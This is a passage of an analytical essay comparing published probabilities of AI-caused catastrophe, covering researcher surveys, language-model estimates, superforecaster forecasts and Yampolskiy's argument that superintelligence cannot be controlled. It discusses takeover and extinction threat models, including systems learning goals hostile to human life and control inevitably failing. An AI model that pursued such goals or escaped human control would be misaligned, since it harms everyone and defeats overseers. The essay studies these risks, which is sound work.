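| 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% | AIRO, four AI models | September 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2030, 2050, 2100 | No |
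| 25% | Dario Amodei | September 2025 | A "catastrophic outcome" | Unclear | Not stated |
| About 50% | Geoffrey Irving | Interview cited in October 2026 | Extinction | None stated | Not stated |
| 70% | Marcus Williams | Reported September 2026 | Extinction | Three years | Assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Above 95% | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Listed in September 2026, original date not given | Extinction | None stated | Yes |
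| 99% to 99.999999%, depending on the report | Roman Yampolskiy | Several dates | AI wipes out humanity | None stated | Unclear |

### What the individuals said

LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, may never have given the estimate attributed to him. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* puts him below 0.01%, "or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out," but quotes no statement of his. The asteroid comparison would imply a much smaller number, since the usual estimate for an asteroid that size is around one in a million per century. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a round-up from September 2026, reports that he called any guess a wild one and said doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." Many people put the probability of nuclear war well above 0.01%, so that remark is compatible with a higher figure. The 0.01% is probably best read as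 shorthand for "negligible".

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave his 25% in September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes it as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Axios, which reported the original remark, now lists his estimate as 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome," which could leave most people alive.

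Hubinger's figure is the easiest to trace. He leads alignment research at Anthropic, and after a colleague resigned in September 2026 with a warning about superintelligence, he wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade." *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the post correctly but a few lines later changes "within the next decade" to "by 2030". *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) omits "more than" from its headline but includes what others left out, that Hubinger thought current risks were low and that his number was for a future without proper safeguards.

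Other researchers gave estimates at about the same time. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high," according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without giving a time frame. Williams, of OpenAI, reportedly said 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and developers don't coordinate a slowdown.

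The sources are thinner again for the highest estimates in the table. Shendruk lists Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for decades, at above 95%, with no quotation or date. The condition is clear from the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, Field's survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives 99%, Axios gives 99.99% and TechRadar gives 99.999999%. These figures differ by less than one percentage point, but they imply very different chances of survival: one in 100, one in 10,000 and one in 100 million.

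Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess." His own estimate is 10% to 20%. Shendruk calls every P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign," which is a fair description of many of them. A hunch like Hinton's may already reflect his doubts, so correcting it for model error risks counting them twice.

### How much of the spread comes from wording

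Estimates of AI catastrophe depend heavily on the time horizon, so a P(doom) without a date is hard to interpret. AIRO's four models put the probability at 12.3% by 2100, 0.47% by 2030 and 0.01% within twelve months, in forecasts made on the same day. The twelve-month figure matches LeCun's estimate, and the 2100 figure is close to Hinton's. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100, about a seventeenfold increase.

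The definition of catastrophe varies just as much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates human extinction from the permanent loss of civilization and from irreversible disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any meaningful say in their future. Disempowerment could happen gradually, without a single identifiable disaster, and people disagree about whether it counts as doom. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal online poll, about 80% of 21 respondents said it did not, but the survey question that 1,321 AI researchers answered includes it if it is permanent and severe.

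High probabilities are common when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, defined as roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. LEAP's experts gave a 0.3% chance by 2030 of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. The two panels could have given these estimates even if they agreed completely about the future.

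Estimates that look comparable can also differ in whether they assume superintelligence will be built. Suppose someone is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and thinks there is an even chance that anybody builds it this century. Their overall probability for the century is then about 48%, plus whatever they allow for weaker systems. An estimate of 99.99% without that assumption would leave at most one chance in 10,000 that superintelligence never arrives, including the chance that governments prevent it with a ban. People who quote Yudkowsky's or Yampolskiy's number next to LEAP's usually don't mention this difference.

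But wording can't account for the whole gap. LeCun's and Yudkowsky's estimates both refer to extinction and neither has a deadline, yet their odds differ by a factor of about 190,000. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) labels LeCun's scenario "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI." Someone who believes that can expect very advanced AI without expecting catastrophe, so putting the same condition on both estimates would not make them agree. LeCun and Yudkowsky have different risk models, and at least one must be badly wrong.

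### The researcher survey

The best-known survey figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Its 2,778 respondents had published at six leading AI venues and made up about 15% of those contacted. The survey took place in the fall of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk reexamined the raw answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

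The mean is more than three times the median because no answer can be more than 5 points below the median, but some are much further above it. Half of the answers were 5% or lower, so they contribute at most 2.5 points to the 16.2% mean. At least 13.7 points must come from the upper half, so its answers average at least 27%.

Whether to quote the median or the mean depends on the purpose. The median describes a typical researcher's estimate. The mean gives every respondent's probability equal weight, as if each were equally likely to have the right risk model. This is the same linear averaging used in the formula for model error. Quoting only the median hides that a sizeable minority thinks the danger is large.

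Averaging log-odds gives a different answer from the mean or the median. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 1% has −4.6, 0.01% has −9.2 and 99% has +4.6. If nine people say 1% and the tenth says 90%, the median is 1%, the mean is 9.9%, and the log-odds average, converted back to a probability, is about 2%. If one of the nine changes their answer to one in a million, the mean hardly changes, but the log-odds average falls to about 0.8%. A single answer of exactly 0% reduces it to zero, and some of the researchers did answer 0%.

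The wording of the question changed the answers in ways that are hard to defend. Grace and colleagues asked other randomly chosen respondents how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause the same outcome. This is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways combined. Yet the median rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose to 19.4%. A third version added "within the next 100 years" and had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. In another question, participants had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. That assumption should raise the risk, if anything, but the mean for extremely bad outcomes was only 9%.

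Grace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite a more extreme case. In an earlier study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events. AI researchers may be less suggestible, but a respondent whose answer doubles when the question is reworded probably has no settled probability to report.

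Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same question from people attending an event at Harvard. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5% and their median was in the 40–60% band. They had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and they answered more than two years after the researchers in Grace's survey. Those researchers also selected themselves, though probably less strongly.

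### Two camps or one wide spread

*The Economics of p(doom)* cites Field's survey as support for the common description of the AI debate as a split between two camps. Experts who see AI as a tool that people can control give low probabilities of catastrophe, while those who see it as an agent that people cannot control give high ones. The difference comes partly from how familiar the experts are with the main arguments about AI safety.

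A LessWrong post, *Various AI doom pathways (and how likely they are)*, infers a similar split from an online poll in which the lowest and highest answer ranges drew the most votes. It argues that the answers should form a single hump if people differed only over details, and that two humps suggest people use fundamentally different methods.

A commenter disputed this reading of the poll. On the log-odds scale, the outer ranges of such a poll extend forever, because there is always a smaller probability, while the inner ranges are bounded. If opinion is spread widely enough, most of a distribution with a single peak will therefore fall in the outer ranges. The commenter found that the results fitted a normal distribution of log-odds with a mean of −2.5 (about 8%) and a standard deviation of 5.

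The reply's arithmetic is correct. With those two values, about 34% of answers would lie below 1%, about 17% above 90%, and only 30% between 10% and 90%. A chart in ordinary percentages would therefore appear to show two camps, even though the curve has a single peak. But the curve is so wide that about two thirds of the answers would fall between 0.06% and 92%, which is hardly a consensus around 8%. The poll's answer ranges are also too few and too broad to distinguish one very wide peak from two overlapping ones, so the poll doesn't rule out two camps either.

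The larger survey gives little sign of a second camp near certainty, at least among AI researchers in 2023. Only about one in twenty answered 70% or more, and most of the other answers are concentrated at low values and become gradually less common at higher ones. Whether there are two camps has some bearing on the correction for model error. If there really are two risk models, a member of either camp who doubts their own model has an obvious alternative, and their fallback probability would be close to the other camp's figure. If opinion is instead spread along a broad continuum, no obvious alternative is available to supply the fallback probability.

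### Ten percent from 241 language models

AI systems' answers vary much less than people's. In November 2026 Kauk put the researchers' question, word for word, to 241 large language models, the systems behind chatbots, from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk ran every model five times at each level of reasoning effort it offered and averaged the runs. The models had no web access. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers.

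Each model's estimate is an average of five runs, while each researcher answered only once, so the comparison makes the models look somewhat more uniform than they are. Based on the variation between runs that Kauk reports, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, still about a quarter of the human figure. The models agree less closely in proportional terms, since 15.8% is more than four times 3.5%.

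AIRO uses fewer models but lets each one search the web and read sources before it answers, according to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), so the models can look up what human forecasters have published. AIRO's figures in the table are the median forecasts of GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on September 10, 2026. For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

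AI models give estimates of around 10%, while Hubinger, Nanda and about half of the researchers asked about loss of control put the risk at 10% or more. These are probabilities of different events, so their similarity doesn't show that a moderate figure is about right. Hubinger's is the probability that everyone dies within ten years. AIRO's is the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and if it rises evenly between 2030 and 2050, it passes through about 2% in 2036. Hubinger's figure would then be at least five times higher over the same period, and for a worse outcome.

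The models' agreement with one another is also weak evidence because they learn from overlapping text, including surveys, interviews and arguments about P(doom). Agreement supports a conclusion only if the answers would probably have been different had the conclusion been false. If the true risk were 1%, or 60%, the training text would be much the same and the models would presumably still answer 10%. Kauk makes the same point, writing that the answers "are not independent judgments" and probably echo published human figures and developers' training choices. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters.

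Having 241 models adds little information if their errors are strongly correlated. By a standard statistical formula, if the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then n models carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The 241 models are therefore equivalent to about two independent models at a correlation of 0.5, and barely more than one at 0.9. Nobody can measure the correlation for this question without knowing the true answer, but shared training data makes a high value plausible.

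Some of Kauk's results suggest that the models aren't simply copying published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates: the typical figure rose from 7.0% at the cheap end of the market to 13.2% at the expensive end. Extra reasoning barely changed the estimate but raised the top of the confidence range. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' but no higher. The higher estimates from stronger models may reflect better reasoning about the danger, or more exposure to the literature by people who worry about it. Kauk's data can't separate these explanations, but he suggests training models on text without published estimates and seeing whether the 10% persists. He used only one English prompt and the models' default settings, so we don't know how much the figure depends on phrasing, which easily moved the human answers.

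AIRO's models have a forecasting record behind them. In July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, an AI model matched superforecasters, people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate, on the institute's benchmark. That is a reason to take such models seriously on questions that resolve within months, but it is much weaker evidence about their forecasts for 2100, since no human or AI forecaster has a record over that span. AIRO's models also gave a higher estimate for 2050 than LEAP's experts, 6% against 2%, so they were not simply repeating the most comparable expert forecast.

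The obvious way to use the 10% when correcting an extreme estimate is as a fallback probability, and it is a defensible starting point as a quick summary of published estimates. Citing the surveys and the language models as separate reasons for choosing it would be a mistake, because the models were very likely trained on the surveys.

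## Superforecasters: less than one percent by 2050

Superforecasters give lower probabilities of AI catastrophe than AI experts or AI models do. Their latest figures come from the ninth wave of LEAP, a three-year Forecasting Research Institute project that puts questions about AI to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The AI question also requires AI to be the direct cause. A future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI wouldn't count.

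| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The superforecasters' medians are as *My P(doom) is 17.42%* reports them.

Superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also count as such an event. The superforecasters' medians for the two suggest that if AI does cause an event that meets the lower threshold by 2050, there is only about a 1 in 80 chance that it also causes a catastrophe that large. Some of LEAP's forecasters said they expected smaller disasters to lead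 to protective rules before anything so large could happen.

### A floor in the experts' forecast

LEAP's experts also gave forecasts for two scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. If these were the only possibilities, and w were the probability of the rapid one, the forecasts for 2050 would fit together like this:

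5% × w + 1% × (1 − w) = 2%.

This makes w 25%. Rapid progress then accounts for 1.25 of the 2 percentage points, so an expert who thought slow progress was perfectly safe would still have to estimate the risk at 1.25%. That is the floor εq from the formula for model error, where the risk model is the assumption that progress will be slow, ε is the 25% chance that it won't be, and q is the 5% risk in that case. To get down to 0.01% without changing the 5%, an expert would need to put the chance of rapid progress below one in 500.

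The floor matters even more over a short period. The forecasts for 2030 imply a probability of about 24% for rapid progress, but that scenario accounts for about four fifths of the experts' 0.3% risk estimate.

These weights are rough because medians don't combine exactly. The expert with the middle answer for slow progress may not be the one with the middle answer for rapid progress, and a third may have the middle answer overall. The forecasts for 2100 imply a different weight, 37.5%, but the weight shouldn't change with the date of the catastrophe, because both scenarios describe progress by 2030.

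The calculation leaves out a moderate scenario that LEAP has also used. Suppose the risk by 2050 is 2% in that scenario, and the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress are 45%, 40% and 15%. The total risk is again 2%, with a much smaller weight on rapid progress. The panel's own probabilities for the scenarios would be better, but they are hard to extract because the scenario question asked panelists to predict a later collective judgment. Readers commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the project's launch announcement, pointed out an error involving that question, and the institute then revised its report.

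The experts' low estimates depend heavily on the belief that people will usually avoid catastrophe even if they build artificial general intelligence (AGI), generally taken to mean AI that can do most things people can do. In the previous wave, most experts expected AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey counts AGI as having arrived once more than half the panel agrees that it exists. If an expert gives AGI an even chance by 2050 and puts the risk of catastrophe by then at 2%, the risk can be at most 4% in the futures where AGI arrives.

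### What an estimate of 0.88% allows

The superforecasters' 0.88% can be checked the same way as the earlier extreme figures. If it already includes their doubts, the product of ε and q can't exceed it. The next table gives the highest fallback probability that each estimate allows.

| Chance of model error (ε) | 0.88% by 2050 | 2.4% by 2100 | 0.01%, no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | any q | 1% |
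| 5% | 17.6% | 48% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 8.8% | 24% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 3.5% | 9.6% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 4.8% | 0.02% |

A superforecaster can admit a one in ten chance of being badly wrong about AI and still publish 0.88%, provided they think the risk by 2050 would be below 8.8% in that case. The experts' 5% for rapid progress and AIRO's 6% for 2050 are both below that limit. Model uncertainty alone is therefore not a good reason to reject the superforecasters' estimate. A critic would have to argue either that ε is well above 10% or that q is higher than these forecasts.

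The estimate attributed to LeCun, below 0.01%, allows a chance of error about 88 times smaller than the superforecasters' estimate does. If he took the experts' 5% as his fallback probability, he could allow only a one-in-500 chance of error.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to LeCun, because his figure is for extinction and LEAP's is for the death of a tenth of humanity. The institute asked about both in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters, held between June and October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and a 0.0001% chance of extinction by then. If the same hundredfold ratio applied to the 0.88%, their estimate of extinction by 2050 would be about 0.009%, which is very close to LeCun's number. But his estimate is probably still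 much more extreme than theirs, because it has no deadline and the probability of extinction can only go up as the period gets longer.

### How the forecasts have changed since 2022

The 2022 tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the results for all causes combined. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 9% and of extinction at 1%, while the experts put them at 20% and 6%. The institute wanted to find out whether people who disagreed could persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

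Superforecasters' estimates for AI have since risen, especially for the near term. Their median for a catastrophe by 2030 rose from 0.01% in 2022 to 0.1% in 2026, while their median for 2100 rose only from 2.13% to 2.4%. A tenfold rise should be unusual. If someone's 0.01% already includes all their doubts, there should be at most a one in ten chance that later evidence will ever raise it to 0.1%. Otherwise they could expect to raise the estimate in future, and should have raised it already. The rise suggests that the superforecasters of 2022 allowed too little for surprises about AI, but it doesn't prove that their original figure was too low, because it is only one change in a group's median and different people may have answered each time.

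Superforecasters' general view of AI had shifted similarly by Wave 8. In the first wave, the largest group (38%) thought AI would most likely be the technology of the decade. By spring 2026, the largest group (43%) chose technology of the century.

### Their record on AI

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, according to *My P(doom) is 17.42%*. Suppose someone had thought there was a 10% chance that superforecasters badly misunderstood AI progress, and that a gold medal was 25% likely if they did. By Bayes' theorem, the result should have raised that 10% to about 55%.

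Forecasters who answer many questions will sometimes be surprised, though, and critics remember the surprises. If a person correctly gives 2.3% to each of 38 unrelated events, there is a 59% chance that at least one will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute had scored 38 tournament questions by mid-2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and the report behind it found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups also underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology. Their similar accuracy gives little reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.88% to the 2% from LEAP's experts, although the tournament's experts were different people.

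Forecasting errors are harder to blame on bad luck when they all go in the same direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares a range of forecasts with the next 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, had forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

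Experts also had trouble forecasting AI progress in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than a year after the report came out.

Todd also finds that AI progress has kept the faster pace it picked up in 2024, which he had half expected to fade. Wave 9 closed in June, three months before the Millennium Prize result, so an expert who had given rapid progress a 25% chance in May might reasonably give it more now. The experts' conditional forecasts imply that raising this chance to 50% would raise their estimate for 2050 from 2% to 3%, and raising it to 100% would raise the estimate to 5%.

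Superforecasters' estimates would probably move by a similar proportion. If they also think rapid progress is five times as dangerous as slow progress, and give it a 25% chance, their 0.88% is a weighted average of 0.44% for slow progress and 2.2% for rapid progress. Someone who fully corrected the superforecasters' mistake about capabilities but shared their other beliefs would arrive at 2.2%. The 2022 tournament supports a multiplier of roughly this size. Superforecasters there more than quadrupled their forecast of extinction from AI when they had to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

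A bad record on capabilities is only indirect evidence about catastrophe, because a catastrophe also requires that capable systems do something extremely destructive, or help people do it, and that nobody stops them in time. We can learn little about either from forecasts of test scores and revenue. Todd also finds that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. They underestimated what AI could do but not how much it would change the economy, and they may not have underestimated its dangers either.

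The record still has some bearing on the risk. Forecasters may have underestimated AI because they assumed it would develop like earlier technologies, and the same assumption may be part of why they think a catastrophe is unlikely. If so, they could be wrong about that too. No one can measure how strong the link is, because the only questions about an AI catastrophe that have been resolved so far covered very short periods.

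### The case for very low probabilities

The superforecasters' 0.88% may already allow for model uncertainty, which is a good argument against correcting it upward. LEAP asked them for a probability, not the output of a model. They earned their reputations on questions where overconfidence lowered their scores, so they have practice allowing for their own mistakes. If they did so here, a further correction would count the same doubt twice.

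Collective forecasts tend to be reliable on questions whose outcomes can be checked. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas. The questions ran from hours to years, so the study can't show whether forecasts for 2050 are reliable.

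Practice on ordinary questions also teaches people little about the difference between 0.1% and 1%. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. A person who says 0.1% when the right probability is 1% loses, on average, less than one ten-thousandth of a point on a scale from zero to one. They would need a great many similar questions to notice the mistake.

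Waiting until 2050 won't settle the matter either. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that the usual way to test a forecast is to set a deadline and wait, but if the forecast is that everyone will die, nobody would be left to see that it was right. LEAP's question is better because most people could survive the event. But if 2050 comes without a catastrophe, that will be only weak evidence for a forecast of 0.88% over one of 20%, since the two gave that outcome about a 99% and an 80% chance. Harford thinks we may learn something about larger risks from smaller losses, and LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage could provide an earlier test. The superforecasters' answers imply about a 35% chance of such an event by 2035.

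Low numbers are also easier to defend over short periods. An estimate of 0.88% by 2050 averages about one chance in 2,800 each year. Forecasters estimating the risk by 2030 know roughly what AI systems exist today and how much time remains, and a catastrophe would have to kill some 800 million people in that time. Someone can think AI will eventually be very dangerous and still think 0.1% is a sensible estimate for the next few years.

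Most disasters that people can imagine also deserve a tiny probability. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated ways for civilization to end, they would have to be 99.3% sure that at least one of them would happen. Nearly all of the 500 must therefore be far less likely than 1%. A forecaster who gives a new disaster story one chance in a million may be treating it like the others.

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* develops this into a general argument against minimum probabilities. It accepts that an outcome in a small system may always have at least a 1% chance or so, but argues that probabilities in large systems tend to go to zero or one. The chance that 20 tossed coins all land heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. Probabilities can also go to zero or one in complicated systems. For example, a large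 random network almost never has a route that visits every point exactly once if its number of links is below a certain threshold, and almost always has one if the number is above it.

The essay uses economic history as evidence and doesn't claim that mathematics can settle what AI will do. Earlier scientific and industrial revolutions began with a burst of innovation, then slowed and finally stagnated. Many had far more impact than AI had when the essay appeared, and none came close to producing superintelligence. The essay concludes from this history that exponential growth eventually needs exponential resources.

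Even a small chance that a model is wrong can make an extreme probability far too low. The figure of one in a trillion for 40 heads assumes that the coins are fair and land independently. If there is even a one in a million chance that all 40 have two heads, the probability of 40 heads is about one in a million, roughly a million times the calculated figure. Estimates that rely on a threshold have a similar problem. Someone who knows that a network is below the threshold can be almost sure that it has no complete route. If they are only 90% sure that it is below, they should put the chance of a route at about 10%, even though almost no network of that size has a 10% chance of having one.

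The historical pattern is better evidence because it gives a reason to think AI is on the safe side of the line, but there have been few such revolutions. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives an event that failed to occur in ten trials a one in 12 chance of occurring in the eleventh. If the ten trials are past revolutions, the rule gives AI about an 8% chance of breaking the pattern. That is the chance of superintelligence, not of catastrophe, so an optimist can still reach a much lower estimate of catastrophe. But they would need separate reasons to think superintelligence would be safe, and those reasons can't come from history if superintelligence has never existed.

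The essay considers an objection of this kind from Google DeepMind researcher Nanda. However large a system is, a person's thinking about it is a small system, and small systems fail a noticeable share of the time. Nanda said he was a firm atheist but would not put the chance of changing his mind after long deliberation as low as 10⁻²⁰. The essay's reply is that evidence also has scale, and that a well-supported pattern should stand until someone produces contrary evidence or identifies a definite flaw. It also places Nanda's argument among questions where evidence is hard to collect, such as Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

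Asking for evidence is fair, and a mass of independent evidence does make ε smaller. But people often can't identify the flaw in a model until it fails. Before the Castle Bravo test, the bomb's designers would have had no definite flaw to point to. Always requiring critics to name the flaw in advance effectively sets ε to zero for every model whose mistakes nobody has found yet.

One reader of the essay accepted that very low probabilities can be reasonable but still put the risk of AI catastrophe at a low percentage. He listed specific ways it could happen, such as a powerful system learning a goal incompatible with human life or someone deliberately building a destructive one, gave each a small probability, and added them up. Three such scenarios at 0.3% each would total about 0.9%, almost exactly the superforecasters' figure for 2050. To lower that total to 0.01%, an optimist would have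 to show that each scenario is about a hundred times less likely than this reader thought.

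## Yampolskiy: 99.9 percent and above

Roman Yampolskiy teaches at the University of Louisville and has worked on AI safety for about fifteen years. Only part of his case for near-certain catastrophe consists of mathematical theorems, which are one of the few kinds of argument whose chance of error might be close to zero.

### The figures and their conditions

Yampolskiy's figure of 99.999999% dates from spring 2024. Elon Musk had put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% or 20%, and Yampolskiy thought this far too low, according to TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)*. That June, Altchek (2024) reported a figure of 99.9% within a hundred years in *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out*, citing Yampolskiy's interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman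 introduces him as someone who puts the chance at 99.99% "and many more nines." When Fridman asks him for the probability, Yampolskiy replies with an analogy and gives no number.

In another interview, Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, the host suggested 99.99% within a century, and Yampolskiy answered, "Keep adding nines." In a September 2026 interview on The Great Simplification, host Nate Hagens put Yampolskiy's estimate above 99%. So in several interviews the host supplied the number and Yampolskiy did not dispute it.

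The condition attached to the number also changes between interviews. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he saw no good long-term outcome "if we create general superintelligences," which leaves open whether anyone will. On Digital Disruption, he based the figure on the premises that companies are a few years from building superintelligence and that nobody knows how to control it. He then included the possibility that humanity decides not to build it in the remaining 0.01%, which makes the estimate unconditional and much harder to defend.

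### What the theorems establish

Yampolskiy's argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program and input. If someone had a checker that could, they could use it to write a second program that takes the text of any program and checks whether that other program would finish when given its own text. The second program then runs forever if the checker predicts that the other would finish, and stops if the checker predicts that it would run forever. When the second program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so no checker can always be right.

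Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which is easy to follow if the property is "dangerous." Suppose someone had a perfect danger detector and wanted to know whether some program finishes. They could write a new program that runs the old one harmlessly and then does something dangerous. The new program is dangerous exactly when the old one finishes, so the detector would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can solve it, there is no perfect danger detector.

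Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, applies this to AI and concludes that nobody can write a test that correctly sorts all possible AI systems into safe and unsafe. He adds his own paradox, in which an AI ordered to "Disobey!" fails to follow the order whether it obeys or not, so no AI can carry out every possible command. The paradox is sound but proves little about AI. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey Yampolskiy co-wrote, notes that the same proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human.

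He then considers gentler forms of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car might brake in the middle of the highway, pull over at the first safe spot, or infer what the passenger needs and drive to a rest stop. In the case furthest from literal obedience, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order. Yampolskiy argues that each step away from literal obedience trades some control for safety, and that no arrangement offers both "with 100% certainty." He also collects impossibility results from control theory, economics, physics and other fields.

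This supports the conclusion that no general guarantee of safety exists. In the same paper he writes that the best people can hope for is a "probabilistically safe system" and that they can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. But in the closing section he goes much further, claiming that no safe design for superintelligence exists. Rice's theorem doesn't imply this, because it only rules out a test that works on every program, and a program can be perfectly safe without such a test.

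### From no guarantee to near-certain extinction

Yampolskiy gets from "no guarantee" to "almost certain catastrophe" by comparing safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, calling it a "perpetual safety machine." He argues that developers would have to create the most complex software ever without bugs on the first try, then keep it bug-free for a century or more while it modified itself and hostile people attacked it. The victim of an ordinary hack can get a new password and credit card, but an existential failure would leave no chance to try again.

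Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break his argument on Fridman's podcast into separate premises. They classify the comparison with perpetual motion as a definition, the continued improvement of AI as a forecast, and the equation of safety with bug-free software as a causal claim. The conclusion they extract is that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, so reaching extinction takes further steps. The whole route looks like this:

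| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| No test can detect danger in every possible program | Theorem |
| Developers won't be able to avoid this limit by designing a system they can verify | Judgment |
| Without a guarantee, control will sooner or later fail | Judgment |
| Nobody will be able to repair the failure | Judgment |
| The uncontrolled system will kill everyone | Judgment |
| Someone will build superintelligence | Forecast, needed only for an unconditional estimate |

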